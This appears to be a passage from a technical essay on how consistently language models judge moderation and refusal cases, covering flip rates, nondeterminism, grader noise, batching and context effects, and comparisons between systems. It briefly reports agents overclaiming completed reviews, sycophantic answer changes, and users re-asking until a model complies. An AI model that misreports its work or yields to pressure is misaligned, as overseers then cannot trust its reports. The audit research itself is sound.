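For agreement above 97%, he recommends one run at temperature zero, three at 0.3 and five at 0.7 or 1.0, or ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures. The data show that three runs are too few for this target at high temperatures, but they don't show that five are enough. The full set at each temperature contains only five responses, so five runs match it by definition.

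These numbers also apply only to finding the most common label. A single run at temperature zero usually finds it but can't reveal any flips. The most common label is also the wrong thing to measure when the concern is that someone will keep asking until the model complies. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, Larsen found that the median number of tries needed to get one was two. He concludes that people can exploit instability even where a model usually refuses. But a median of two means that in about half of these combinations the model complied at least half the time, so in many of them the model did not usually refuse.

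### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, Llama gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a slightly different total can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

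*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, shows that graphics chips aren't the main cause of the changing order. Many engineers had blamed them because a chip's cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable sequence. But when Horace He multiplied the same two tables of numbers on such a chip 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit.

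He traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The order of additions for one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. The server would produce identical output if it received the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send.

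Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

To fix this, He rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem in another program for running models, where a cache of earlier computations also contributes. Yuan et al.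 (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reduce the rounding itself by calculating in 32 bits, while still storing the model's numbers in 16 bits to save memory.

A platform that runs its own model can adopt these fixes, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider to do so. Rounding matters only in close cases. In the check on Jev, about 3% of verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once in five passes, all of them on answers whose average probability of meeting the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6. Deterministic software would give each of these answers the same verdict every time, but the decisions would be just as close, so a small change in the prompt could still reverse them.

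### Subtracting the grader's noise

Some of the measured flips may come from the grader's labeling errors rather than from changes in the model's answers. Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the four models. It agreed with the first grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 32% of requests by the Llama grader's labels and on 27.3% by Claude's.

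Disagreement between two graders is mostly a separate problem from inconsistency within one grader. Claude often chose "partial help" where the Llama grader chose "refusal", but a consistently strict grader gives identical responses the same label, so it cannot produce a flip between them. When Larsen recalculated the flip rate using only the responses on which both graders agreed, it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He rightly warns against treating the difference as grader noise, because borderline responses are most likely both to divide the graders and to reflect real changes in the model.

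When a model gives the same response all five times, any difference in the labels must come from the grader. At temperature zero, the labels differed for one of the 643 requests to which Llama gave five identical responses, and for nine of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5. So the grader caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. The true number is probably higher, because this test can't detect grader errors when the responses differ. Larsen ran the grader, Claude, at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

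An audit can measure the grader's noise directly by having it label the same response twice. The correction is then a subtraction:

model's flip rate = chance that labels of two runs differ − chance that two labels of one response differ

Subtracting the grader's flip rate from the total flip rate works because the variance due to the model and the variance due to the grader add up to the total variance in the labels, and each flip rate is twice the corresponding variance. Suppose an investigator runs 500 requests twice and the labels differ for 60 of them, or 12%. The grader then relabels the first response to each request, and 15 labels change, or 3%. The model's own flip rate is therefore about 12% minus 3%, or 9%. The formula also works with three labels, but not for the share of requests that flip at least once in five runs. It assumes that the grader's random errors are independent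 from one labeling to the next, and it doesn't correct for any consistent bias.

The correction changes Larsen's results a lot for Qwen 2.5 and only a little for Llama. By the same estimate as before, two Qwen 2.5 responses to the same request at temperature zero got different labels about 4.6% of the time. The grader gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses, so only about one percentage point would be due to the model. For Llama, the figures are 2.5% and 0.4%, which would leave about two points. The calculation is rough because the grader's rates cover all four temperatures and identical responses may be easier or harder to grade than others. But it suggests that most of Qwen 2.5's apparent instability at temperature zero could come from the grader.

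Newer graders can be more consistent, at least on some tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents that had left a review incomplete admitted it. The grader labeled each of 774 cases eight times from identical text. It gave the same label all eight times in 91.1% of cases, and individual labels matched the most common label for their case 97.7% of the time. An audit should still measure consistency for its own grader and responses, since the same grader was far more consistent on Llama's responses than on Qwen's.

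### Repeated runs on frontier models

Few studies from 2026 report how often a frontier model changes its verdict on the same request, and none described here repeats Larsen's design on large models. The available results cover narrower sets of requests and vary widely.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, first sent six commercial models thousands of requests, most of them non-harmful. Jordan then repeated each non-harmful request four times to any model that had refused it, at the provider's default settings. Two graders labeled every reply, and a reply counted only if they agreed. GPT-5.6 sol refused 1.9% of these requests only some of the time, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

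These shares depend heavily on how the study counts replies that the graders disagreed about. Under other reasonable rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule every model's share was between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore advises against using the figures to rank the models. The study also never repeated requests that a model answered the first time, so it missed any that the model might have refused on a second try.

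*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a test that used a single prompt, which asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim. Under settings that were supposed to be deterministic, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 when the test was repeated later. Chance could easily explain the drop. At a refusal rate of 30%, two users who sent this prompt would get different outcomes about 42% of the time, but one prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

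Refusals of biology requests were much steadier for at least two models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The main comparisons don't show how often each model contradicted itself, but the comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gives an upper limit on the average for those two. They reached different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials, or 0.9%. A model that often contradicted itself would also often contradict the other, so if the trials were independent, that average cannot be more than about 0.9%, apart from sampling error.

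The stability may come from standard refusal templates, or from a filter around the model that produces some of the refusals, rather than from the models themselves. Almost all the refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few such templates. They have published the label for every trial, so anyone can calculate flip rates for all 19 models.

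## Measuring the effect of wording, neighbouring items and earlier messages

Rerunning an identical request shows how often a model's verdict changes by chance, but not how it would change in other circumstances. With human judges, a second reading on another day tests both, because the judge is in a different mood and has just decided other cases. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to avoid long runs of the same decision, so the previous case can affect the next. For a model, which has no mood and no memory of its last run, the counterpart to the previous case is the rest of its input: the wording of the rule, any other posts in the prompt and any earlier messages. An identical rerun repeats all of that text, so it can't show how the text affects the verdict.

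In an example from Xie and Alanwar, a small Qwen model graded a student's answer to a science question. When the answer was presented alone, the model graded it "correct" with a probability of 0.97. When the prompt also included 24 other students' answers, the model graded the same answer "partially correct", with a probability that rounds to 1. A second random group of answers also led to "partially correct", and a third led to "correct", again with a probability close to 1. Rerunning just one of these prompts would have made the model seem certain.

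If a circumstance changes from post to post in normal use, as the neighboring posts do, its effect is part of occasion noise. The wording of a platform's rule stays the same until someone edits it, so it adds no variation from day to day. Some verdicts may still depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

### Posts that share a prompt

Platforms can save money by putting many posts into one prompt and asking for a list of verdicts, because the model then processes the rule only once. This is also called batching, but it differs from the server batching described earlier, in which separate prompts run together on the same hardware.

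Xie and Alanwar tested the effect of judging items in batches on three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short answers and guessing a reviewer's star rating. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, always at temperature zero. The batched test was run three times, with the items randomly divided into new batches each time. Xie and Alanwar turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment was at least insulting or harassing.

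Almost any edit to a prompt changes some verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar measured a baseline by keeping the batches the same and making trivial changes, such as renaming the items from "c0" to "m0" or rewording the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one at a time to measure the effect of rounding.

| Change | Harmful comments and short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, run one at a time | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–0.4% |
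| Same batches, most disruptive trivial change | 4.2–8.4% | 1.3–2.2% |
| New random batches | 11–22% | 2.9–3.9% |
| New random batches, models with 14 to 32 billion parameters | 6–15% | not tested |

Changing the neighbouring items changed far more decisions than trivial edits did, except on star ratings, which were easy for the models. Larger models were generally more consistent, but the difference was sometimes small. On harmful comments, new batches changed 14.6% of decisions for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 15.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Smaller batches didn't help much. Even with only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those on single items.

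Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in Jev, a commercial model that was moderating Chinese video comments. On two test sets, grading comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions. Rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions, so an audit based on reruns would have missed most of the instability.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found similar effects when models chose studies for five literature reviews. Putting 20 studies in each prompt instead of one changed 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions and 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's, depending on the review.

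### Why accuracy barely moves

A platform that checked only accuracy would probably approve batching. Xie and Alanwar measured the models' ranking accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the five smaller models, batching changed this measure by between −0.033 and +0.010 on comments and short answers.

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors move to different posts:

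flip rate = errors in the first condition + errors in the second − 2 × errors in both

If a model is wrong on 25% of posts in each of two conditions, the flip rate can range from 0%, when the errors are all on the same posts, to 50%, when the model gets no post wrong in both conditions.

An overall score can improve even when most of the changed decisions get worse. In one of the literature reviews, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that gives extra weight to finding relevant studies. Of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became correct and 85 became wrong. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a related problem in five models that score search results together. They ranked passages almost equally well, but when the passages were reordered, the sets each model kept overlapped by only 66% to 84%.

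### Order, position and membership

Putting a post in a new random batch changes which other posts are in the prompt (membership), their order, and the post's own position. To separate the effects of these factors, Xie and Alanwar changed some and kept the others fixed. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on harmful comments.

| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
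| Order of the other comments | 9.3% |
| Order of the whole batch, including the comment's own position | 12.8% |
| The other comments and their order, but not the comment's position | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.9% |

A flip rate is twice a variance, so subtracting one flip rate from another gives the contribution of a single factor. Changing everything flips 14.9% of decisions. Reordering the same comments flips 12.8%, so membership, meaning which comments appear together, accounts for 2.1 percentage points. Changing everything except position flips 13.0%, so position accounts for 1.9 points. The other 10.9 points come from order and any interaction between position and membership. Across the five models and the two harder tasks, order caused 62% to 80% of the flips and membership at most 14%.

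Order can matter because the model writes its verdicts one at a time, with the posts and its earlier verdicts already in its context. Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before a verdict and edited the preceding text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the text of the neighboring posts changed 9% to 26%. Reordering the other posts changed 4.0% of decisions on the first post in a batch, which has no verdicts before it, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other positions tested.

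### Why small effects on scores cause many flips

Suppose a model has an underlying score for every post and flags those above a threshold. Neighbouring posts shift each score up or down a little, and a decision can flip only if the score is closer to the threshold than the size of the shift. If the typical shift doubles, roughly twice as many posts are close enough to flip. Because the typical shift is a standard deviation, the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that the neighbouring posts add.

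If the scores follow a bell curve and the effect is small, the flip rate is approximately:

flip rate ≈ (√(2*D*) / π) × e^(−*h*²/2)

*D* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the neighbors, and *h* is the distance from the average score to the threshold, in standard deviations. When the model flags half the posts, *h* is 0. In that case, a *D* of 1% flips 4.5% of decisions, and a *D* of 10% flips about 14%. The loss in ranking accuracy is proportional to *D*, so a *D* of 1% barely lowers it.

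Fewer posts are near the threshold when violations are rare. If the model flags 3% of posts, a share of 1% flips only about 0.8% of all decisions. But half of those flips are from flagged to unflagged, so about one flagged post in eight would not be flagged in a different batch.

The noise is also hard to average away because flips grow roughly with the square root of the added variance. Averaging the scores from nine arrangements would cut the added variance to a ninth but the flips only to about a third. A majority vote does worse because it doesn't account for how far each score is from the threshold. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models grade every batch in up to nine orders and took the majority verdict for each item. With three orders, 71% to 76% of the flips between batches remained. With nine, which required grading each batch nine times, 52% to 60% remained. Some of the remaining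 flips are due to batch membership, which reordering can't change. They estimate that nine orders would still leave 42% to 45% if membership had no effect.

This model of scores and thresholds simplifies by assuming that neighbors affect every post equally. When Xie and Alanwar fitted it to the voting experiment, it matched the measured flip rates to within a percentage point. But it underestimated the share of items that got mixed verdicts across fifteen batches by 1.8 points, which suggests that some items are more sensitive than others.

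Batching also changes some verdicts consistently. The decision from one random batch differed from the decision on the item alone 10.9% to 19.8% of the time, and the majority decision over fifteen random batches still differed 8.4% to 17.8% of the time. Judging each item in its own prompt removes the influence of neighbouring items, but the verdicts aren't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the batch majority and the single-item decision disagreed, the batch majority matched the human label more often.

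### Earlier messages in a conversation

Some services feed posts into one long conversation, so the model's previous verdicts remain in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used 63 items to ask 12 models whether to approve code, allow forum comments or call meals healthy. Each item came either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed answers. The study ran every combination ten times at a temperature of 1.

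The model's most common answer differed with and without a history in 15.3% of comparisons, and in 10.9% for forum comments. Some of these differences are due to chance, but probably not many, since answers without a history were about 97% consistent. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied without a history. A history of five earlier questions had about as much effect as one of fifty.

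The paper's own formula shows that "yes" became more likely after all three kinds of history, by about 11 percentage points after mostly "no" answers, 10 after mixed answers and 5 after mostly "yes". Temkit instead describes the models as drifting toward "no" and usually following the majority of their earlier answers, so the direction of the effect is less clear than the paper suggests. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano called an angry demand for a refund inappropriate in all ten runs without a history, and appropriate in all ten after mostly "no" answers. The complaint may have looked mild next to the hate speech and threats before it, although that wouldn't explain why a mostly "yes" history also made "yes" more likely. The direction of the changes doesn't affect the flip rates.

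Temkit also concludes that five one-sided answers have the same effect anywhere in a conversation of 50, but the test doesn't show that the five answers had any effect. The other 45 were evenly mixed, and a fully mixed history shifted the same two models by about as much. A more useful control replaced the earlier verdicts with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for a small Llama model, so most of it came from the earlier verdicts rather than the length of the conversation.

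An earlier verdict on the *same* item has a clearer effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, each text came with a note that described it as a revision and gave a random "prior score" below 4. Seven of the models gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points, and the share reaching the acceptance level of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. In a second test, on company data with human labels, a note with a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of correct verdicts to that label. A platform that shows one model's verdict to the model handling the appeal therefore shouldn't count the second verdict as independent.

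Users' messages also matter, especially for refusals, because people often argue with a chatbot. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed exchanges with eleven frontier models, with and without a single line of pushback from the user. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict and others only questioned the model's answer. The models most swayed by one kind were not reliably those most swayed by the other, so an audit needs to test both. It should also record whether each changed answer corrected a mistake or introduced one.

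### The wording of the rule and the answer options

Testing the effect of wording requires rewrites that keep the original meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. Another model rewrote the policy by changing its grammar, replacing words with synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people then had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions, strictness and other legal features. As a baseline, Weng and colleagues ran the same prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the changes in verdict between those runs from the changes seen with the rewrites.

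| Model | Flips between identical runs | Extra flips after an equivalent rewrite | Flips from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | none | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both changed 8% to 9% of their verdicts after a rewrite, but nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened without it. For some models, moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than any other edit, and it added 9.1 percentage points to the share of verdicts that DeepSeek-V3.2 changed.

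The last column tests whether the models use the policy at all, since a model that ignored it would pass the rewriting test perfectly. When the lenient policy replaced the strict one, 516 verdicts flipped, and 515 of them went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. For every model, this real change flipped more than four times as many verdicts as the average rewrite, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the four smaller models respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The results also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewrites of the first policy and the most affected by rewrites of a second one. A platform should therefore run the test on its own rules.

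When Majumdar and colleagues added reasons and details to the policy, 95% to 96% of random Bluesky posts kept the same verdict. The 4% to 5% that changed was still more than the 2.7% that human reviewers considered unsafe. Some of the changes may have been desirable, because the longer versions of the policy contained more information.

Which letter stands for which answer can also affect a model's decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" changed Gemma 2 9B from too strict to too lenient on one test set. The share of acceptable items it wrongly flagged fell from 26% to 4%, while the share of violations it missed rose from 6% to 46%.

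The wording around a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes 200 sexual-content requests, each with an introduction that mentioned a lawyer. A Llama model refused 11 requests with one version of the introduction and 12 with another that had the same meaning, while Apertus refused 34 with one version and 57 with the other.

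### Typos and informal spelling

Users' spelling also varies for reasons unrelated to the rule. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* tested models on 3,822 passages about pairs of people, with questions that could invite a stereotype. The models chose between two options and "neither". The experimenters put a typo in about three out of ten words, which they considered close to real user text.

| Model | Released | Verdicts changed | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
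|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

Gemma, the newest model, was about nine times as stable as Llama, the oldest. Across the five kinds of change, which included informal spelling and missing punctuation, Gemma changed 0.7% to 1.8% of its verdicts and Llama changed 4.3% to 12.3%. The four models come from different companies and differ in more than age, so the comparison doesn't show that age caused the difference.

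The typos moved the older models' verdicts in one direction. Llama switched from answering "neither" to choosing a person 240 times and switched back only twice, while GPT-5.4's changes were split almost evenly between the two directions. This is possibly because answering "neither" requires understanding the whole passage, while a single legible fragment can be enough to choose a person. The experiment tested stereotypes, not rule violations, but if moderation works the same way, an older model might wrongly remove more posts from people who type carelessly.

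### A test plan

The model-railway forum can test these effects with its 300 posts, but it only needs to test circumstances that vary or might change in its own service. For instance, if it always sends each post in a new conversation, it can skip the first two rows below.

| Circumstance | What to vary | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring posts | At least three random divisions into batches of the usual size | The same batches with renamed items, and each post alone |
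| Earlier messages | Histories with mostly violations, few violations and an even mix | A new conversation, and a history of unrelated questions |
| Wording of the rule | At least three rewrites that people have checked for equivalence | The original wording, and a deliberately stricter rule |
| Answer format | The order and letters of the options | The original format |
| Spelling | Light typos and missing punctuation | The unedited post |

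In every row, the forum should also rerun each prompt unchanged. These reruns may show almost no flips at temperature zero, so the forum should also test a trivial edit, such as renaming the items. Otherwise, it could mistake a general sensitivity to any change in the text for an effect of neighboring items.

Counting the changes in each direction is the simplest way to check whether they are random or systematic. Suppose 40 of the 300 verdicts change when the forum starts batching, 29 from "allowed" to "violation" and 11 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Hida and colleagues also used. It treats the posts as independent, but posts in the same batch can influence one another, so the forum should confirm the result with new batches.

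Counting directions can't detect steady shifts that cancel out, as when batching makes the model stricter on some posts and more lenient on others. For that, the forum needs at least two runs or random batches in each condition:

steady part = flip rate between conditions − ½ × flip rate within the first − ½ × flip rate within the second

The result is the average squared difference between a post's chances of being flagged in the two conditions. It is zero if no post's chance differs between the conditions. The table shows this result for two of the small models that Xie and Alanwar tested on harmful comments. The flip rate for single comments is close to zero because the models were run at temperature zero.

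| | Gemma 4 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, alone and in batches | 49% and 31% | 48% and 48% |
| Flips between a comment alone and in a batch | 19.7% | 16.1% |
| Flips between two random batches | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Steady part | 13.2 points | 7.4 points |

Gemma 4 became more lenient in batches, and nearly all its flips were from flagged to not flagged. GLM-4 flagged the same share of comments with or without batching, so counting flips in each direction would not have revealed an effect. But its steady part of 7.4 points shows that batching made it consistently stricter on some comments and more lenient on others.

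## Comparing models and services on the same content

The formula for the steady part of a difference also works for two models that judge the same posts. One more step then divides the lasting disagreement into strictness and pattern:

disagreement between two models = ½ × flip rate of the first + ½ × flip rate of the second + (difference in violation rates)² + pattern part

In the three-model example, Models 1 and 3 disagree 33% of the time. Chance accounts for 23.5 percentage points of this, the average of their flip rates (20% and 27%). Their difference in strictness accounts for 1 point, because they flag 60% and 50% of posts and the square of that difference is 0.01. The remaining 8.5 points come from lasting disagreements about particular posts.

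The direction of disagreements between models is informative even when a study runs each model only once, as most published comparisons do. If one model were simply stricter than another, it would flag everything the other flagged and more. Strictness therefore can't explain why only the more lenient model flags a particular post.

### Seven systems and 125 target groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared four general-purpose language models, two moderation services and Google's Perspective API. They built each test sentence from a quantifier ("all" or "some"), one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hateful phrases, and usually added a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference in scores between groups comes from the group's name. The combinations produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and they added about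 380,000 positive and neutral ones.

Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The average score for the hateful sentences varied widely, from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems also differed in their pattern of scores for two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
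| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave lower scores than DeepSeek did to sentences about "woke people", but higher scores to the same sentences when they named Christians instead. Models 1 and 3 differed in a similar way.

Applying the crossed model to these twelve averages gives 0.021 for level noise² and 0.004 for stable pattern noise². Most of the level noise comes from Mistral's service. Without it, level noise² falls to 0.003, slightly below the pattern noise². Fasching and Lelkes chose the two groups as examples of large disagreement, so these figures don't represent all 125.

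The systems disagreed about most groups. For 98 of the 125, the standard deviation of the seven average scores was above 0.2. The standard deviation was only 0.09 to 0.12 for three slurs, partly because scores near the maximum cannot differ much. For the most severe anti-Black slur, every system's average was at least 0.81.

The verdicts also depend on each system's cutoff. Fasching and Lelkes estimated cutoffs of 0.63 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's, and found that the language models' cutoffs varied from group to group.

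Differing standards probably explain much of the disagreement. The experimenters gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see each model's own concept of it. Some test sentences combined a slur with praise, as in "All [slur] are great people". When the slur targeted Black people, Claude's average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. A written policy would normally specify whether such a sentence breaks the rule.

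Fasching and Lelkes also see signs of bias in the unequal treatment of groups. But some of the inequality may be policy, because a platform may intend to protect religions more than political camps or hobbies. Running the same sentences through each system with one written definition would show how much disagreement remains, and human labels would show which systems are biased relative to that definition.

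The language models in the study date from 2024, and Chance and Chang note that Perspective API has since been deprecated. Their audit of reclaimed slurs is the most similar recent study, but it covers far fewer groups. No newer study described here repeats the full design.

If systems differed only in strictness, an operator could make them agree by adjusting each one's cutoff. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a test of moderation models under stricter and looser policies, with a separate cutoff chosen for each. One model, Qwen3Guard, still had a 19.2% lower F1 score on users' requests under the loose policy than under the strict one. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The drop suggests that the model and the loose policy rank requests differently. But a looser policy also leaves fewer violations to find, which tends to lower F1 even when the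 ranking is equally good.

### The same policy, but different rules

The Bluesky study comes closer to measuring noise because every model received the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues supplied 177 rules, made up of label definitions, general principles and detailed exceptions. The models had to give each post one label, such as "rude", "porn" or "no moderation".

The models still differed in how strict they were and in which posts they flagged. Judging from the published accuracy figures, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged about 5% of random posts and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 3%. Yet GPT-5.6 caught only 58% of the posts that human reviewers considered unsafe, while Gemini caught 67%. If GPT-5.6 were just a stricter version of Gemini, it would have caught at least as many. The evidence is thin, though, because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts and the difference is two or three of them.

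Majumdar and colleagues also examined whether models relied on the same rules. They used posts that Bluesky had already labeled, where agreement was lowest, and asked each model to quote the parts of the policy that supported its decision. When two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, chose the same label, they also cited the rules with similar frequency. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means that ranking the rules by how often each model cited them gives the same order for both. When the labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58.

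These correlations compare total citations over many posts, so they don't show whether the two models cited the same rule for the same post. Part of the drop is also automatic, because a model that chooses "porn" will usually quote the definition of porn. A better test of agreement on the rule would compare citations for each post that both models labeled the same way. This would still measure only how the models justify their decisions, since they wrote the justifications afterward.

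Many of the disagreements were about which label a post should get, not whether it broke the policy. Gemma often chose "sexual" or "figurative" (for sexual art) where Qwen chose "porn". Both models flagged a crude post about Christ, but Gemma labeled it intolerant and Qwen labeled it rude. In other cases, Gemma flagged a post as rude and Qwen allowed it, citing the policy's exceptions. A yes-or-no audit would count only these last cases. That is appropriate if all the labels lead to the same action, but if "porn" leads to removal and "sexual" to a warning, the audit has to compare labels.

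Two of the study's authors then reviewed each disagreement and decided whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27 on that question and 0.25 on how well each model's quotations supported its own decision. The kappa between human reviewers had been 0.81 when they labeled the whole collection as safe or unsafe. Choosing among four options is harder than choosing between two, but the size of the drop suggests that the models disagreed mostly on posts that people also find difficult.

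The reviews also help to separate bias from noise. Where Gemma chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time, so Qwen was probably biased toward the more severe label. Where the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, the reviewers agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. The platform may need to define "rude" before anyone can measure bias in those cases. Repeated runs would show how many disagreements are stable, and experienced moderators could provide a stronger reference than the authors.

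### Ambiguous rules as a cause of disagreement

AI companies write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for weak points in these documents by finding requests that models respond to differently.

Researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They paired these values at random and had AI models write requests in which the two conflicted. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and a grader scored how strongly each answer favored each value. More than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests produced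 disagreement among most of the models.

Different companies have different specifications, so the researchers looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share one. Three graders checked each answer against that document. All five models failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five different answers all fail, the specification may not permit any answer. For instance, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and these principles can conflict when a researcher asks a risky question.

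The result shows that disagreement is useful for finding defective rules. It is weaker evidence that defective rules *cause* disagreement, because a difficult request could make models disagree and lead to violations even under a clear rule. The five models also differ in size and training, and GPT-4o is older than the April 2025 specification that the graders applied. An investigator could test the cause directly by putting a rule in the prompt, clarifying its wording and checking whether the models' answers converge.

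Agreement among models doesn't prove that a rule is clear. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues think the specification required them to write it.

The graders provide better evidence about ambiguity because all three judged the same 5,000 answers against the same specification. Zhang and colleagues report how often each grader objected and how often each pair disagreed, so we can calculate how often each grader in a pair was the one that objected.

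| Pair of graders | Disagreement | Only the first objected | Only the second objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 32.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Claude was the strictest grader on average, objecting to 48% of answers compared with about 36% for each of the others. Yet o3 objected to about one in ten of the answers that Claude accepted. By the formula at the start of this section, differences in strictness account for only about 1 of the 28 percentage points of average disagreement. Even if the whole gap between two graders' objection rates is attributed to strictness, it explains only about 30% of the disagreement. The rest is a mixture of pattern and occasion noise, consistent with Messing's finding that graders differ mostly over particular items.

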